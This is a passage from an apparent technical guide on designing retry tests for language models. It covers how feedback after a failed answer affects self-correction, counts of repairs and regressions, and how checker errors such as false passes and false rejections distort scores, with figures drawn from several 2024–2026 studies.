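Giving each version the same number of attempts is enough for a simple loop, but some correction methods call the model many times within a single round. In BiVerify, for example, a model checks and revises its own solutions to maths problems. The method allows at most four checks, but *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 27.8 model calls per problem after the first solution. Comparing it with three fresh draws would be unfair because BiVerify would use many more model calls.

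Their results also illustrate how much a retry test gains from having a checker. They had each model solve a problem three times from scratch and chose the answer by consistency among the solutions. Average accuracy across seven model settings was 43.6%, slightly lower than the 45.6% for single answers. If a checker with the right answers had picked out any correct solution among the three, accuracy would have been at least as high as for any one of them alone. In a retry test, the checker makes this selection every time it stops the loop.

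### Repairs and regressions

A net gain can hide many answers that got worse. If a model's full-pass rate rises by 10 points, it may have fixed 10% of the answers and left the rest alone, or fixed 30% and broken 20%. The first outcome is much better for someone who can't check the answers.

Loops like the one in Meeseeks avoid part of this problem because they stop when an answer passes, so the model can't then make it worse. In BiVerify, the model checks its own answer without being told whether it is right. It first checks the answer against the conditions in the problem, for example by substituting it into an equation, and then checks the reasoning step by step. Both checks can use software for exact calculations. If a check fails, the model revises the solution or the check itself, and it accepts an answer only after it passes both checks. A faulty check can therefore lead the model to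 replace a correct answer.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 170 competition problems with seven model settings, for a total of 1,190 cases. The first answer was right in 543 cases and wrong in 647. They also tested two versions that each used only one of the checks, and two earlier methods, ProgCo and ProgCo-Py, in which the model uses programs to check its answer.

| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Net gain |
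|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 61 | 20 | 41 |
| ProgCo-Py | 79 | 23 | 56 |
| BiVerify, conditions only | 119 | 15 | 104 |
| BiVerify, reasoning only | 210 | 22 | 188 |
| BiVerify, both checks | 261 | 22 | 239 |

All five methods changed a similar number of right answers to wrong ones. BiVerify did better because it corrected more wrong answers, which the net gains alone wouldn't have shown.

Separate counts also help predict which models a method will help. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, then:

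change in accuracy = repair rate × (1 − p) − damage rate × p

The change is zero when p equals:

repair rate ÷ (repair rate + damage rate)

ProgCo repaired 9.4% of the wrong answers and damaged 3.7% of the right ones, so it should start to lower accuracy once a model gets more than about 72% of its first answers right. BiVerify repaired 40.3% and damaged 4.1%, which puts its break-even point at about 91%. Both break-even points are rough, because the repair and damage rates vary between models. But results for the strongest setting, DeepSeek-Flash with thinking switched on, roughly matched them. Its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.6% with ProgCo and stayed at 88.8% with BiVerify.

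That last result shows no net change from BiVerify, but the model's score fell from 30 correct answers out of 30 to 29 on one set of problems and rose from 31 out of 50 to 32 on another. The model therefore changed at least one right answer to a wrong one and corrected at least one wrong answer.

Even the counts in the table leave something out, because they compare only the first answer with the last. In another 27 cases, BiVerify turned a wrong answer into a right one and then lost it again. Altogether, the models found a right answer at some point in 831 of the 1,190 cases: the 543 that began right and 288 that became right later. The score therefore depends on which answer counts:

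| Answer that counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 45.6% |
| Last | 65.7% |
| Any | 69.8% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the 27 lost repairs and the 22 damaged answers. Counting a correct answer from any attempt is reasonable if the user will have a reliable checker. Otherwise, the user has to rely on the last answer, and the higher figure overstates performance by 4 points.

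Retry tests that stop at the first full pass still need to count results for each constraint separately. In the task with 72 video comments, suppose the model shortens an overlong comment but uses a forbidden word to do it. The comment fails one of the five checks before the change and one after, so its partial credit stays at 80%. The record should show one repair and one regression, because a model that keeps swapping one fault for another needs different help from one that doesn't change its answer.

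For each round after the first, a designer can calculate:

repair rate = constraints broken before and met now ÷ constraints broken before
regression rate = constraints met before and broken now ÷ constraints met before

These two rates resemble Multi-IF's correction and forgetting ratios, but here the model rewrites its answer to the same task, with no new requirements. A designer should be able to calculate both rates for Meeseeks from the files that Meituan LongCat's software saves after each round.

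The repair rate includes some fixes made by luck. Retries that don't tell the model which constraint it broke provide a baseline, because they show how often it fixes the constraint anyway.

### When hints make the score fall

A model can break more than it fixes in later attempts. In Rontogiannis and colleagues' programming test, where one model gives hints to another, two of the five models did worse with them. The table shows the average percentage of requirements each model passed, with GPT-4.1-mini giving the hints.

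| Model | Without hints | With hints | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 | −28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 | −9.5 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 | +0.9 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 | +8.3 |

The hints moved o4-mini from third to first and GPT-4.1-mini from second to fourth. If the ranges that Rontogiannis and colleagues give beside these averages are standard deviations across the 55 tasks, each model's change in average score has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points. In that case, o3-mini's gain is indistinguishable from zero, GPT-3.5's large drop is certainly real, and the other three changes are about twice their standard errors.

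Rontogiannis and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that tests without feedback "severely underestimate" what models can do. Two models improved by 7 or 8 points, one barely changed, and two got worse. When GPT-4o-mini gave the hints instead, most models gained very little and GPT-4.1-mini's score fell again.

A score can fall like this because the test counts only the final version of the code, even if an earlier one was better. Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's drop partly to its small context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and partly to its failure to write out complete solutions again when asked. A model that returns only the file it changed may follow the hint correctly and still lose credit for everything it left out. If the test had counted each model's best version, no score could have fallen, but the designer wouldn't have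 learned that some models did worse with extra rounds.

The breakdown by type of requirement shows that repairs and regressions happened together. Every model improved on requirements about datasets and the software environment, but two models' total scores still fell, so those two must have lost more on other requirements. The improvement on this type of requirement isn't surprising, since a hint could give the exact name of a dataset that the model had never seen. A repair that depends on such a hint is better evidence of a model's ability to use information than of its ability to find its own mistakes.

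### Failures that remain after 20 rounds

Each extra round gives the model another chance to pass, even with a bad answer that the checker wrongly accepts. Yet nearly all the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 fell short after 20 rounds. Wang, Chen and colleagues similarly report that models tested on Meeseeks-Multilingual kept failing to meet all the constraints despite repeated feedback.

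There are too many remaining failures for every task to be equally hard and every attempt independent. Under those assumptions, a model that passed 36% of tasks per attempt would have failed only about 0.01% of them after 20 rounds, which is less than one task out of 700. Some tasks must therefore have had a very low chance of passing each time the model tried them.

The results from each round can help explain why a model keeps failing. If it fails the same constraint 20 times, the constraint may be too hard for it, or the checker may be rejecting good answers. If it fails different constraints in turn, it is probably breaking one while repairing another. A designer can also send the original request in a new conversation. If the model then passes, the task was possible, and the history of failed attempts may have made the model do worse.

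The overall ranking in Meeseeks-Multilingual was stable by the fifth round, but the first attempt may account for most of that order, so the stability isn't evidence that the test ranks models by their ability to correct themselves. In the 2025 table, the seven models finish in almost the same order as they start, except that the two DeepSeek models swap places and one tie is broken. Ranking the models by recovery share instead puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of its thinking version, which it never beat on full-pass rate.

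The regional rankings may have taken longer to settle just because they use fewer tasks, which makes them noisier. But models could also differ in how they respond to feedback, since some might learn a rule about Japanese kana from one message while others need several. Repeating the whole run a few times would help distinguish these explanations, because a real difference should appear each time, while the effect of lucky passes on the order would vary between runs.

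## Choosing what the model is told after a failure

After a failed attempt, a retry test can send the model anything from a vague complaint to the exact edit that would fix the answer. The table shows six levels of information for one example. The model was asked for a story of at most 400 words that includes the word "wolf", but it wrote 410 words and left out "wolf".

| Information given | Message to the model | What the model still has to do |
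|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Catch the faults before it answers |
| A request to check | "Please check your story against my request, then send me the final version." | Decide whether anything is wrong, find it and fix it |
| The failure | "That story doesn't meet my request. Please try again." | Find the faults and fix them |
| The failed constraints | "The story is over the word limit and doesn't include 'wolf'." | Work out how much to cut, and make the changes |
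| The measured values | "The story has 410 words and the limit is 400. 'Wolf' appears 0 times." | Choose edits that don't break anything else |
| The fix | "Delete the second sentence, which has 14 words, and change 'dog' in the last line to 'wolf'." | Carry out the edits |

The request to check has to follow every answer, or it would reveal which answers failed. The messages below it in the table all depend on the report of a failure being true.

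Some levels of feedback give the same information for some constraints. If the model is told that "wolf" is missing, adding the measured count of zero gives it nothing new. The measured value is useful for a word limit, because a model told only that its story is too long might cut five words or fifty. If a task has just one constraint, as in MultiCodeIF's repair test, reporting a failure also identifies the constraint.

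Each level in the table leaves the model with one less task than the level above, so comparing the two gives an idea of how hard that task is. Suppose a model repairs 20% of its failed stories after a bare failure notice, 60% when the message names the broken constraints, and 63% when it also gives the word count. This model is bad at finding its faults but fairly good at fixing them. The comparison works only if every level starts from the same failed answers.

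### Correction before the first answer

A model that gets no message can still correct itself before it answers. Reasoning models write out long reasoning first, and *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes several habits that are more common there than in ordinary step-by-step answers. The model may stop at a doubtful step (often writing "wait"), recheck a result, go back to an earlier step or try a different approach. Developers can train a model on examples of such reasoning from a stronger model, or use reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can verify. With reinforcement learning, the habits can emerge without anyone marking individual steps.

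ComplexIF offers the most direct evidence of how much reasoning helps models follow instructions, because Xu and colleagues ran the same models with different reasoning settings. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B, whose reasoning can't be switched off, scored 12.7% at low effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. By comparison, going from Qwen3.5 4B to 27B added only about 7 points.

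Xu and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain came from planning and how much from checking. Someone with access to the working text could count how often a draft in it breaks a constraint that the final answer meets.

The gain also required many more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). With reasoning on, the Qwen models' responses grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Without reasoning, a model could write seven or eight answers with that many tokens. If a checker is available to pick out a good one, those extra attempts might do as well as the reasoning, so a fair comparison would give both settings the same number of tokens.

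Reasoning can also prevent some of the easy mistakes that feedback would otherwise fix, as may have happened with the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Meeseeks.

### Asking for a check without reporting a fault

Self-correction without outside feedback has a poor reputation, largely because of a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues. They found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without such feedback. Some earlier reports of success had depended on information about the right answers, which a user normally wouldn't have.

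Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks where self-correction does work. They had five models answer questions and then revisit every answer, right or wrong. The biggest gains came on SAT problems, where the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Revisiting the answers removed an average of 66% of the models' errors, taking Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%.

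On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same two models did slightly worse after the second look. Haiku spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. Across the larger benchmark that included these questions, models gained more on task types that two judging models rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second look with solving the problem again from scratch, so some of the gains may have come from the extra work rather than from spotting mistakes.

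Most constraints in instruction-following tests are easy to check, so asking a model to check its answer ought to help more with them than with difficult reasoning. A model only has to reread the story to see whether the word "wolf" is missing. Counting 410 words without a program is harder, and deciding whether the story is funny is harder still. A designer could therefore expect different results for keywords, lengths and tone, and should report them separately.

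Models can also find many errors that someone else has planted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash add one error to each of a set of answers by another model. For example, it might change a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a comment from a simulated user:

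| Share of planted errors fixed | Without a comment | With a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The comment helped the weaker model far more, because the stronger one found most of the errors anyway. But this test is easier than correcting one's own mistakes. A model may well notice a wrong command if it can write the right one, but when it makes the mistake itself, it may not know the right command. Every answer was faulty, so the models also didn't have to decide whether to leave a good answer alone.

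RefineBench's results are much less encouraging about unaided correction. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 subject areas, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 answers these questions, and a response passes only if every answer is yes. When Lee and colleagues asked for improvements without guidance, a model could revise its response over five turns in total and decide when to stop.

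Across all 34 models, the changes ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 1.8 points was among the larger ones, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was also about 70% shorter after the first turn. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it used its third turn to confirm that its solution was consistent instead of looking for another way to solve the problem.

The gains are low partly because of the type of problem. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 points on RefineBench but about 13 points on AIME 2024, a maths contest. A model can test a maths answer against the problem, but it can't test an essay against a checklist it has never seen.

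### Reporting the failure and nothing else

When a model is told only that its answer is wrong, it no longer has to judge that for itself, so the main difficulty becomes finding the error. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight models and six sets of reasoning questions. The model writes its solution in separate steps. If a checker with the right answer rejects the solution, the model reviews the steps to find the first faulty one. Software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

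Models found their mistakes more easily when they wrote in separate steps. Depending on the model, they went back far enough to remove the first mistake in 36% to 90% of cases, compared with 17% to 67% when they had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. Three Claude models decided where the first mistake was, so these figures depend on their judgment. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach a correct answer if no mistake remained in the part they kept.

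Samanta and colleagues also removed the outside checker, so the models had to judge for themselves whether each solution was correct. The models then fixed 10.8% of the initially wrong solutions and made 3.9% of the initially correct ones wrong. They became worse at recognizing correct solutions as the loop went on, and Samanta and colleagues conclude that judging correctness is the main obstacle to fully automatic correction. A test that tells the model when it has failed removes that obstacle, so its results are a poor guide to how well a model can correct itself without that help.

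A fault can be in a specific part of the answer, or it can be something the answer leaves out. In the task with 72 video comments, a model told only that it failed may have to check all 72 to find the one that is too long. If a story is missing the required word "wolf", the model has to compare the story with the request. Numbering the comments could help the model find an overlong comment but not a missing word.

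Even so, a bare pass-or-fail report can provide much of the benefit of more detailed feedback. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tests whether models can write out graphs (networks of points and links) that satisfy a set of constraints. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had three rounds with one of four kinds of message. Pass-or-fail feedback raised a quality score by 0.046 over plain retries, which involved no checking. Naming the category of the failed constraint added 0.008, and giving the expected and observed values added another 0.008.

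Pass-or-fail feedback therefore accounted for 75% of the total gain. However, the plain retries had no checker to identify good answers, so the model could have spoiled them in later attempts. Some of the 75% may come from protecting good answers rather than repairing bad ones. A plain retry that stops when an answer passes would separate the two effects, so it's the better baseline for a retry test.

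### Naming the requirement

In the guided version of RefineBench, which lists the failed checklist items, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 8.1% to 91.4% in five turns and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 98.4%. Smaller models improved less, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching only 30.1%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. To support this, they ran a third version in which the model received the whole checklist but no verdicts. The table shows full-pass rates for the two models they tested this way.

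| Model and message | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no guidance | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no guidance | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, failed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

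On the second turn, Gemini gained 41 points from seeing the whole checklist and 47 from seeing only the items it had failed. Llama did slightly better with the whole checklist than with only its failed items. So nearly all of this first improvement came from learning what the grader wanted, not which parts of the answer were wrong. A good writer might have guessed some of the items, but a model that didn't guess them hadn't necessarily failed to notice a mistake.

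Verdicts made a bigger difference in later turns. Between the second and fifth turns, Gemini gained 5 points when given the whole checklist and 18 when given the failed items, while Llama gained 3 and 27. Once a model knows all the criteria, new reports of which ones it still fails appear to keep it improving.

In another version, Lee and colleagues limited the feedback to half of the checklist items. The models accurately addressed the items they received but still struggled with the others, so a user who mentions one fault can't assume that the model will look for the rest.

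A test whose requests already state every constraint can still use the whole-checklist version as a control. After a failure, the user repeats all the constraints without saying which ones the answer broke. For the story, the message would be "Please make sure that the story has at most 400 words and includes 'wolf', 'superman' and 'Meeseeks'." If this works as well as naming the faults, the model needed to be reminded of the constraints but not told which ones it had broken.

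Models that do well on the first attempt don't always use feedback well. GPT-5 passed 27.5% of the problems at first, more than any other model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 79.0% after four rounds of guidance. OpenAI's older o3-mini went from 19.5% to 98.2%. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. One guess is that their 10,000-token limit for reasoning models cut off some long answers.

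### Adding the place and the measured value

More detail about a failure sometimes helps a model and sometimes doesn't. In programming, it can help to point out where the error might be. *FLARE* (2026) describes a method that predicts which line of a faulty program is suspicious and adds that line to the output from running the program. With the smaller of two search budgets, this raised the success rate from 50.3% to 54.9% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark and from 53.8% to 58.5% on BigCodeBench. With the suspicious line but not the program's output, the rates were 50.9% and 50.4%, so the two kinds of information worked best together.

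*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found the opposite effect when it tested three older models on maths word problems. All three did worse when told where the error was. The hint may have drawn attention to the faulty solution, which remained in view. In Samanta and colleagues' method, by contrast, software deletes the faulty step, so the model can't copy it.

The same paper reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% without help, and DeepSeek fixed 16.7%. But DeepSeek got 94% of the 500 problems right, so it had only about 30 errors to correct and fixed about five. With so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

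*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) separates fixing the reported fault from fixing the whole answer. Models that can read images had to write plans for puzzles, and every kind of feedback started from the same first answers. The success rates were close together:

| Feedback | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 36.1% |
| Type of error and failing cells | 35.4% |
| Three frames showing the fault | 39.6% |
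| None, with five fresh attempts | 36.5% |

The frames helped the models fix the fault they showed. The first revision cleared it in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. But 132 of those 175 plans failed somewhere else, leaving only 43 solved puzzles. The full-pass rate alone would hide most of the feedback's effect, and the rate of fixing the reported fault alone would overstate its usefulness, so a retry test should record both.

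When constraints interact, fixing one can also break another. Cutting ten words from the story may remove the keyword "superman", and giving the model an exact word count doesn't prevent that. One simple remedy is to list the constraints that the answer already meets and ask the model to keep meeting them, but a designer would have to test whether this helps.

In some tasks, the most useful detail is a list of things that would work. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two small models on 50 text games that required a short plan of commands. The models had up to four attempts at each game. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the second command failed because the chest was already open.

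| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Labelled place and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Place, rejected command and valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

The list of valid commands accounted for most of the gain, and the format hardly mattered. Places and observed values may still be useful in other tests. The second kind of message contained almost nothing new here, because the original error message already gave the number of the failed command and the model could see its own plan. A word count of 410 would be new information, because a model can't easily work it out from the story.

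The valid commands also revealed facts about the game, including that the chest was open. In most instruction-following tasks, the request already contains everything the model needs, so suggesting an edit would save the model some work but probably wouldn't produce such a large gain.

### Explaining the mistake

Naming a checklist item can bring a model close to a perfect score, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Feedback Friction* that a full explanation of the mistake often doesn't. They gave Llama and Claude models up to ten attempts at questions from nine sets, including maths contests, science questions, general knowledge and multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the right answer and, for some of the sets, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

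The explanations helped. On AIME 2024, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with them, compared with about 47% when it was told only "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it reached 96.5%, compared with about 86%. But progress usually slowed after two to four rounds, and every model stopped short of the score that Jiang and colleagues calculated it would reach if it used all the sound feedback. Even the best models fell short by 15 to 25 points on AIME.

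To find out why the Claude models never solved some problems, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the failures. Depending on the question set, it attributed up to 31% of them to poor feedback and 63% to 100% to "feedback resistance". Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

The "resistance" category covers any failure to use sound feedback, so its name is misleading. A model might ignore the explanation, or accept it and make a new mistake. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers under the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten attempts. They may have understood the feedback but been unable to do the calculation.

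On multiple-choice questions, models also tended to keep choosing the same one or two options after being told that those options were wrong. With four options and ten attempts, a model that never repeated an answer would always find the correct one by its fourth attempt. The Llama models ran at temperature zero, which makes repetition more likely. When Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature, drew 25 answers and discarded those the model had already tried, the scores improved but still fell short of the target.

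Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both studies, so differences between models explain little of the contrast with RefineBench. In RefineBench, its score rose from 8.4% to 93.3% in five turns. The feedback there contained the criteria the judge would apply, and the model could often meet a criterion by adding or changing a passage. In *Feedback Friction*, the goal, a correct answer, was clear from the start. The feedback explained the error, but the model still had to solve the problem, and an exact answer leaves less room for generous judging than an essay does.

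Writing constraints can resemble either case. Adding the word "wolf" is like meeting a checklist item, since telling the model what is missing is nearly enough to fix it. Writing 72 comments of exactly seven characters is more like multiplication, because a model can get it wrong even when the rule is clear. Clearer feedback has limited value for such constraints, and a low recovery share may mean that the task is hard rather than that the model ignores feedback.

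### Testing whether the content matters

Any message after a failure gives the model new text to work from and another chance. A researcher can test whether the content of an error message matters by replacing it with a message of the same kind about something else. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, did this with theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. They tested the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning switched off, and the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

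Each problem came with one of the model's failed proofs, which stayed the same throughout. The table shows how many problems the model solved at least once in four independent tries.

| What the model received with the theorem | Qwen (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Request and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the correct error message | 41 | 30 |
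| The same, with a shuffled error message | 39 | 32 |
| Request, failure notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the correct error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with a shuffled error message | 26 | 16 |

When the failed proof was hidden, shuffled messages (real error messages from other problems) worked about as well as the correct ones. With more attempts per problem, Qwen's success rate was 1.73 points higher with correct messages than with shuffled ones, but the 95% range was −2.06 to +5.62 points, so the true difference could be zero.

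Error messages can still help when the model also sees its failed attempt, since a message about a particular line is hard to use without that line. When Qwen could see its failed proof, it solved 40 problems with the correct message, 26 with a shuffled one, and 27 with a wrong message matched to the correct one in type and length. DeepSeek-Prover showed no such benefit.

Most of Qwen's benefit came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the outdated notation of Lean 3. The error message pointed this out, and the number solved rose from 8 to 25. On the other 117 problems, the gain was about 4 points and could have been due to chance. So the message helped mainly with one kind of fault, which, like a missing keyword, is easy to fix once pointed out.

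Showing the models their failed proofs hurt more than the error message helped. When shown its failed proof without an error message, Qwen reproduced it exactly in about 17% of tries and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. When Li and Li instead showed a failed proof of a different theorem, the copying almost disappeared and the models solved 42 and 33 problems. Even with the correct error message, neither model solved more problems than it did with the plain request and no sign of failure.

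A separate experiment let the models build up a history over up to 64 attempts at 11 problems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of its runs when it kept its failed proofs and their correct error messages, and in 62.8% when every attempt started afresh. With so few problems, that difference is uncertain. The difference was much larger for DeepSeek-Prover, which succeeded in 24.5% of runs with the history and 75.3% without it.

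Proofs may be an extreme case, because a failed proof can be wrong from its first line. A 410-word story with one word missing is nearly finished, and the user may want to keep it. Showing the faulty answer probably helps more when most of it is right. Designers can test this by hiding the answer in one version of their experiment. They can also send a message taken from another task, such as a complaint about that task's keyword. That message would be false, so it belongs in a separate control, not in the main score.

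### Matching the message to the question

The right message depends on how the model will be used. If nobody will check its answers, the test should send no message and use the product's reasoning setting. If the product will add a second pass but has no checker, the test should ask the model to check its answer, and the score has to include the answers that were right to begin with.

Software that checks constraints such as length and keyword counts has already measured them, so there's little reason to withhold the numbers from the model. A test of a product that uses such software should give the model the same message after a failure that the product will. Testing with a vague complaint would underestimate the product's performance, while hints from a model that has seen a correct solution would inflate the results.

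Chat is harder to imitate because people complain in different ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted users' negative feedback in real conversations into four types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for clarification. A test that always sends a precise list of faults represents only some of these users. Following each failed answer with a bare failure notice in one run and a list of failed constraints in another would give a range for what users might experience.

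Too much help can make strong models hard to compare. Seven models in RefineBench finished between 95.5% and 98.4% with guidance, so the final scores hardly separate them. Telling models only that they failed would leave more of the work to them and probably spread out their scores. Giving the exact fix is useful for finding out why a model keeps failing. If it still fails after being given the right edit, it may have trouble with editing, or the checker may be wrong.

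Whatever message the model gets, checking the named constraint directly is safer than asking a judge which answer is better overall. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the answer revised with feedback had fixed the planted error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of cases when Qwen3-8B had made the revisions, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without feedback were apparently also hard for the judge to detect, so a general comparison would have missed much of the feedback's benefit.

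## Guarding against wrong feedback and lost correct answers

The messages in a retry test are only as accurate as the checker that produces them. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the loop ends, and if it rejects a correct one, it reports an error to the model that doesn't exist.

### Wrong answers that pass

False acceptance is a checker's approval of an answer that breaks a constraint. A loop that stops at the first pass gives every unsolved task another chance of this in each round. If the checker has an independent 3% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the share of never-solved tasks that it has passed after r rounds is:

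1 − 0.97ʳ

That comes to 9% after three rounds, 14% after five and 46% after 20. If a model solves 70% of tasks on the first attempt and never solves the rest, its full-pass rate after 20 rounds will be 84%, and about one pass in six will be false.

Random errors like these can be seen in the results. Once a model has stopped solving new tasks, its chance of passing the remaining ones should drop to zero, but with these errors it would level off at 3% per round.

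Many checkers don't err at random, though. They have blind spots, which are kinds of wrong answers that they always accept. For example, a program that searches a story for the letters "wolf" will also accept "werewolf". Suppose 3% of the never-solved tasks lead to such an answer in the first round. If the model keeps making the same mistakes on the other tasks, the share of false passes is still 3% after 20 rounds. If the model varies its answers, the checker may wrongly accept more of them, and the share could climb to 46% or higher.

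The extreme case is a constraint that nothing checks, such as the formal tone of the comments in the Meeseeks task. A model could go through all 20 rounds without any feedback on it. An answer that violates this constraint still passes if it meets the others, so the round-by-round results look normal and only someone who reads the answers will notice the error.

More attempts don't dilute the false passes. If a model has a chance c of solving a task on each attempt, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then:

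share of passes that are right = c ÷ (c + f × (1 − c))

With f at 3%, this is 97% for a task the model solves half the time, 79% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 25% for one it solves 1% of the time. Later rounds consist mostly of hard tasks, so late passes are the least reliable.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this on Python problems. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each problem in the HumanEval benchmark. The researchers accepted solutions that passed the benchmark's own tests, then ran them on a larger set of hidden tests. Accepted solutions from weaker models were more often wrong, and some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they had. When the researchers subtracted points for each wrong answer accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten,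 and for some weak models it was zero. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in maths, where false passes persisted as the number of attempts grew and were more common on harder problems.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini judged maths solutions without seeing the right answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from the 14B version, presumably because the stronger model's errors were more convincing.

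Rajput and colleagues divide the number of false passes by the number of wrong answers, while Stroebl and colleagues divide it by the number of passes. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), which tests a loop for repairing logic programs, also uses the second measure and calls it the "incorrect PASS rate". Suppose the small model is wrong 60% of the time and the large one 10% of the time. With the acceptance rates above, about 15% of the small model's passes are false but only 6% of the large one's, because the large model makes far fewer errors, even though the checker misses a larger share of them.

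### Correct answers sent back

False rejection is the opposite mistake. If an answer meets five constraints and the checker misjudges each one 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Meeseeks's reported checking accuracy of 98.4% is in the same range. At this accuracy, a checker is more likely to reject a right answer than to pass a wrong one, because one mistaken verdict is enough to reject a right answer. An answer that breaks exactly one of the five constraints passes only if the checker misses that fault and judges the other four correctly, which happens about 2% of the time.

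Random false rejections can make a model look good at correcting itself. Suppose that 60% of first answers are right and the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of those, so the recorded full-pass rate is 54%. If the model resubmits the six wrongly rejected answers per hundred tasks unchanged, most will pass the second time, giving it a recovery share of about 12% without repairing anything. A designer can find these cases by looking for unchanged answers that received a different verdict.

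A consistent fault in the checker is worse. A program that counts words when the task asks for characters will reject the same good answer in every round, and will accept an answer only if it breaks the real constraint. Even well-tested programs can develop such faults. When Xu and colleagues updated ComplexIF's checkers to match the latest IFBench code, the saved answers that had shown three of the tasks to be possible no longer passed. They kept the tasks and counted them as failures for every model. In a retry test, it's worth rerunning the checker on saved good answers after every update, to find such tasks before a model uses 20 rounds on one.

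A stricter judge may accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. On hard maths problems, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a model's wrong answers. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected roughly 15% of the right ones.

### A loop that lowered accuracy

Both errors appear in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, again without being given the right answer. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

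The researchers then fed the verdict and its explanation back to the model for five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. On the five question sets, only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up right. Since accuracy still fell by 2.6 points, somewhere between a twelfth and a seventh of the initially correct answers must have become wrong.

Wrong verdicts may not account for all of the lost correct answers. The message to the model included a request for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, so the model was asked to change even right answers that had been judged right. A retry test that stops at the first passing answer avoids this problem.

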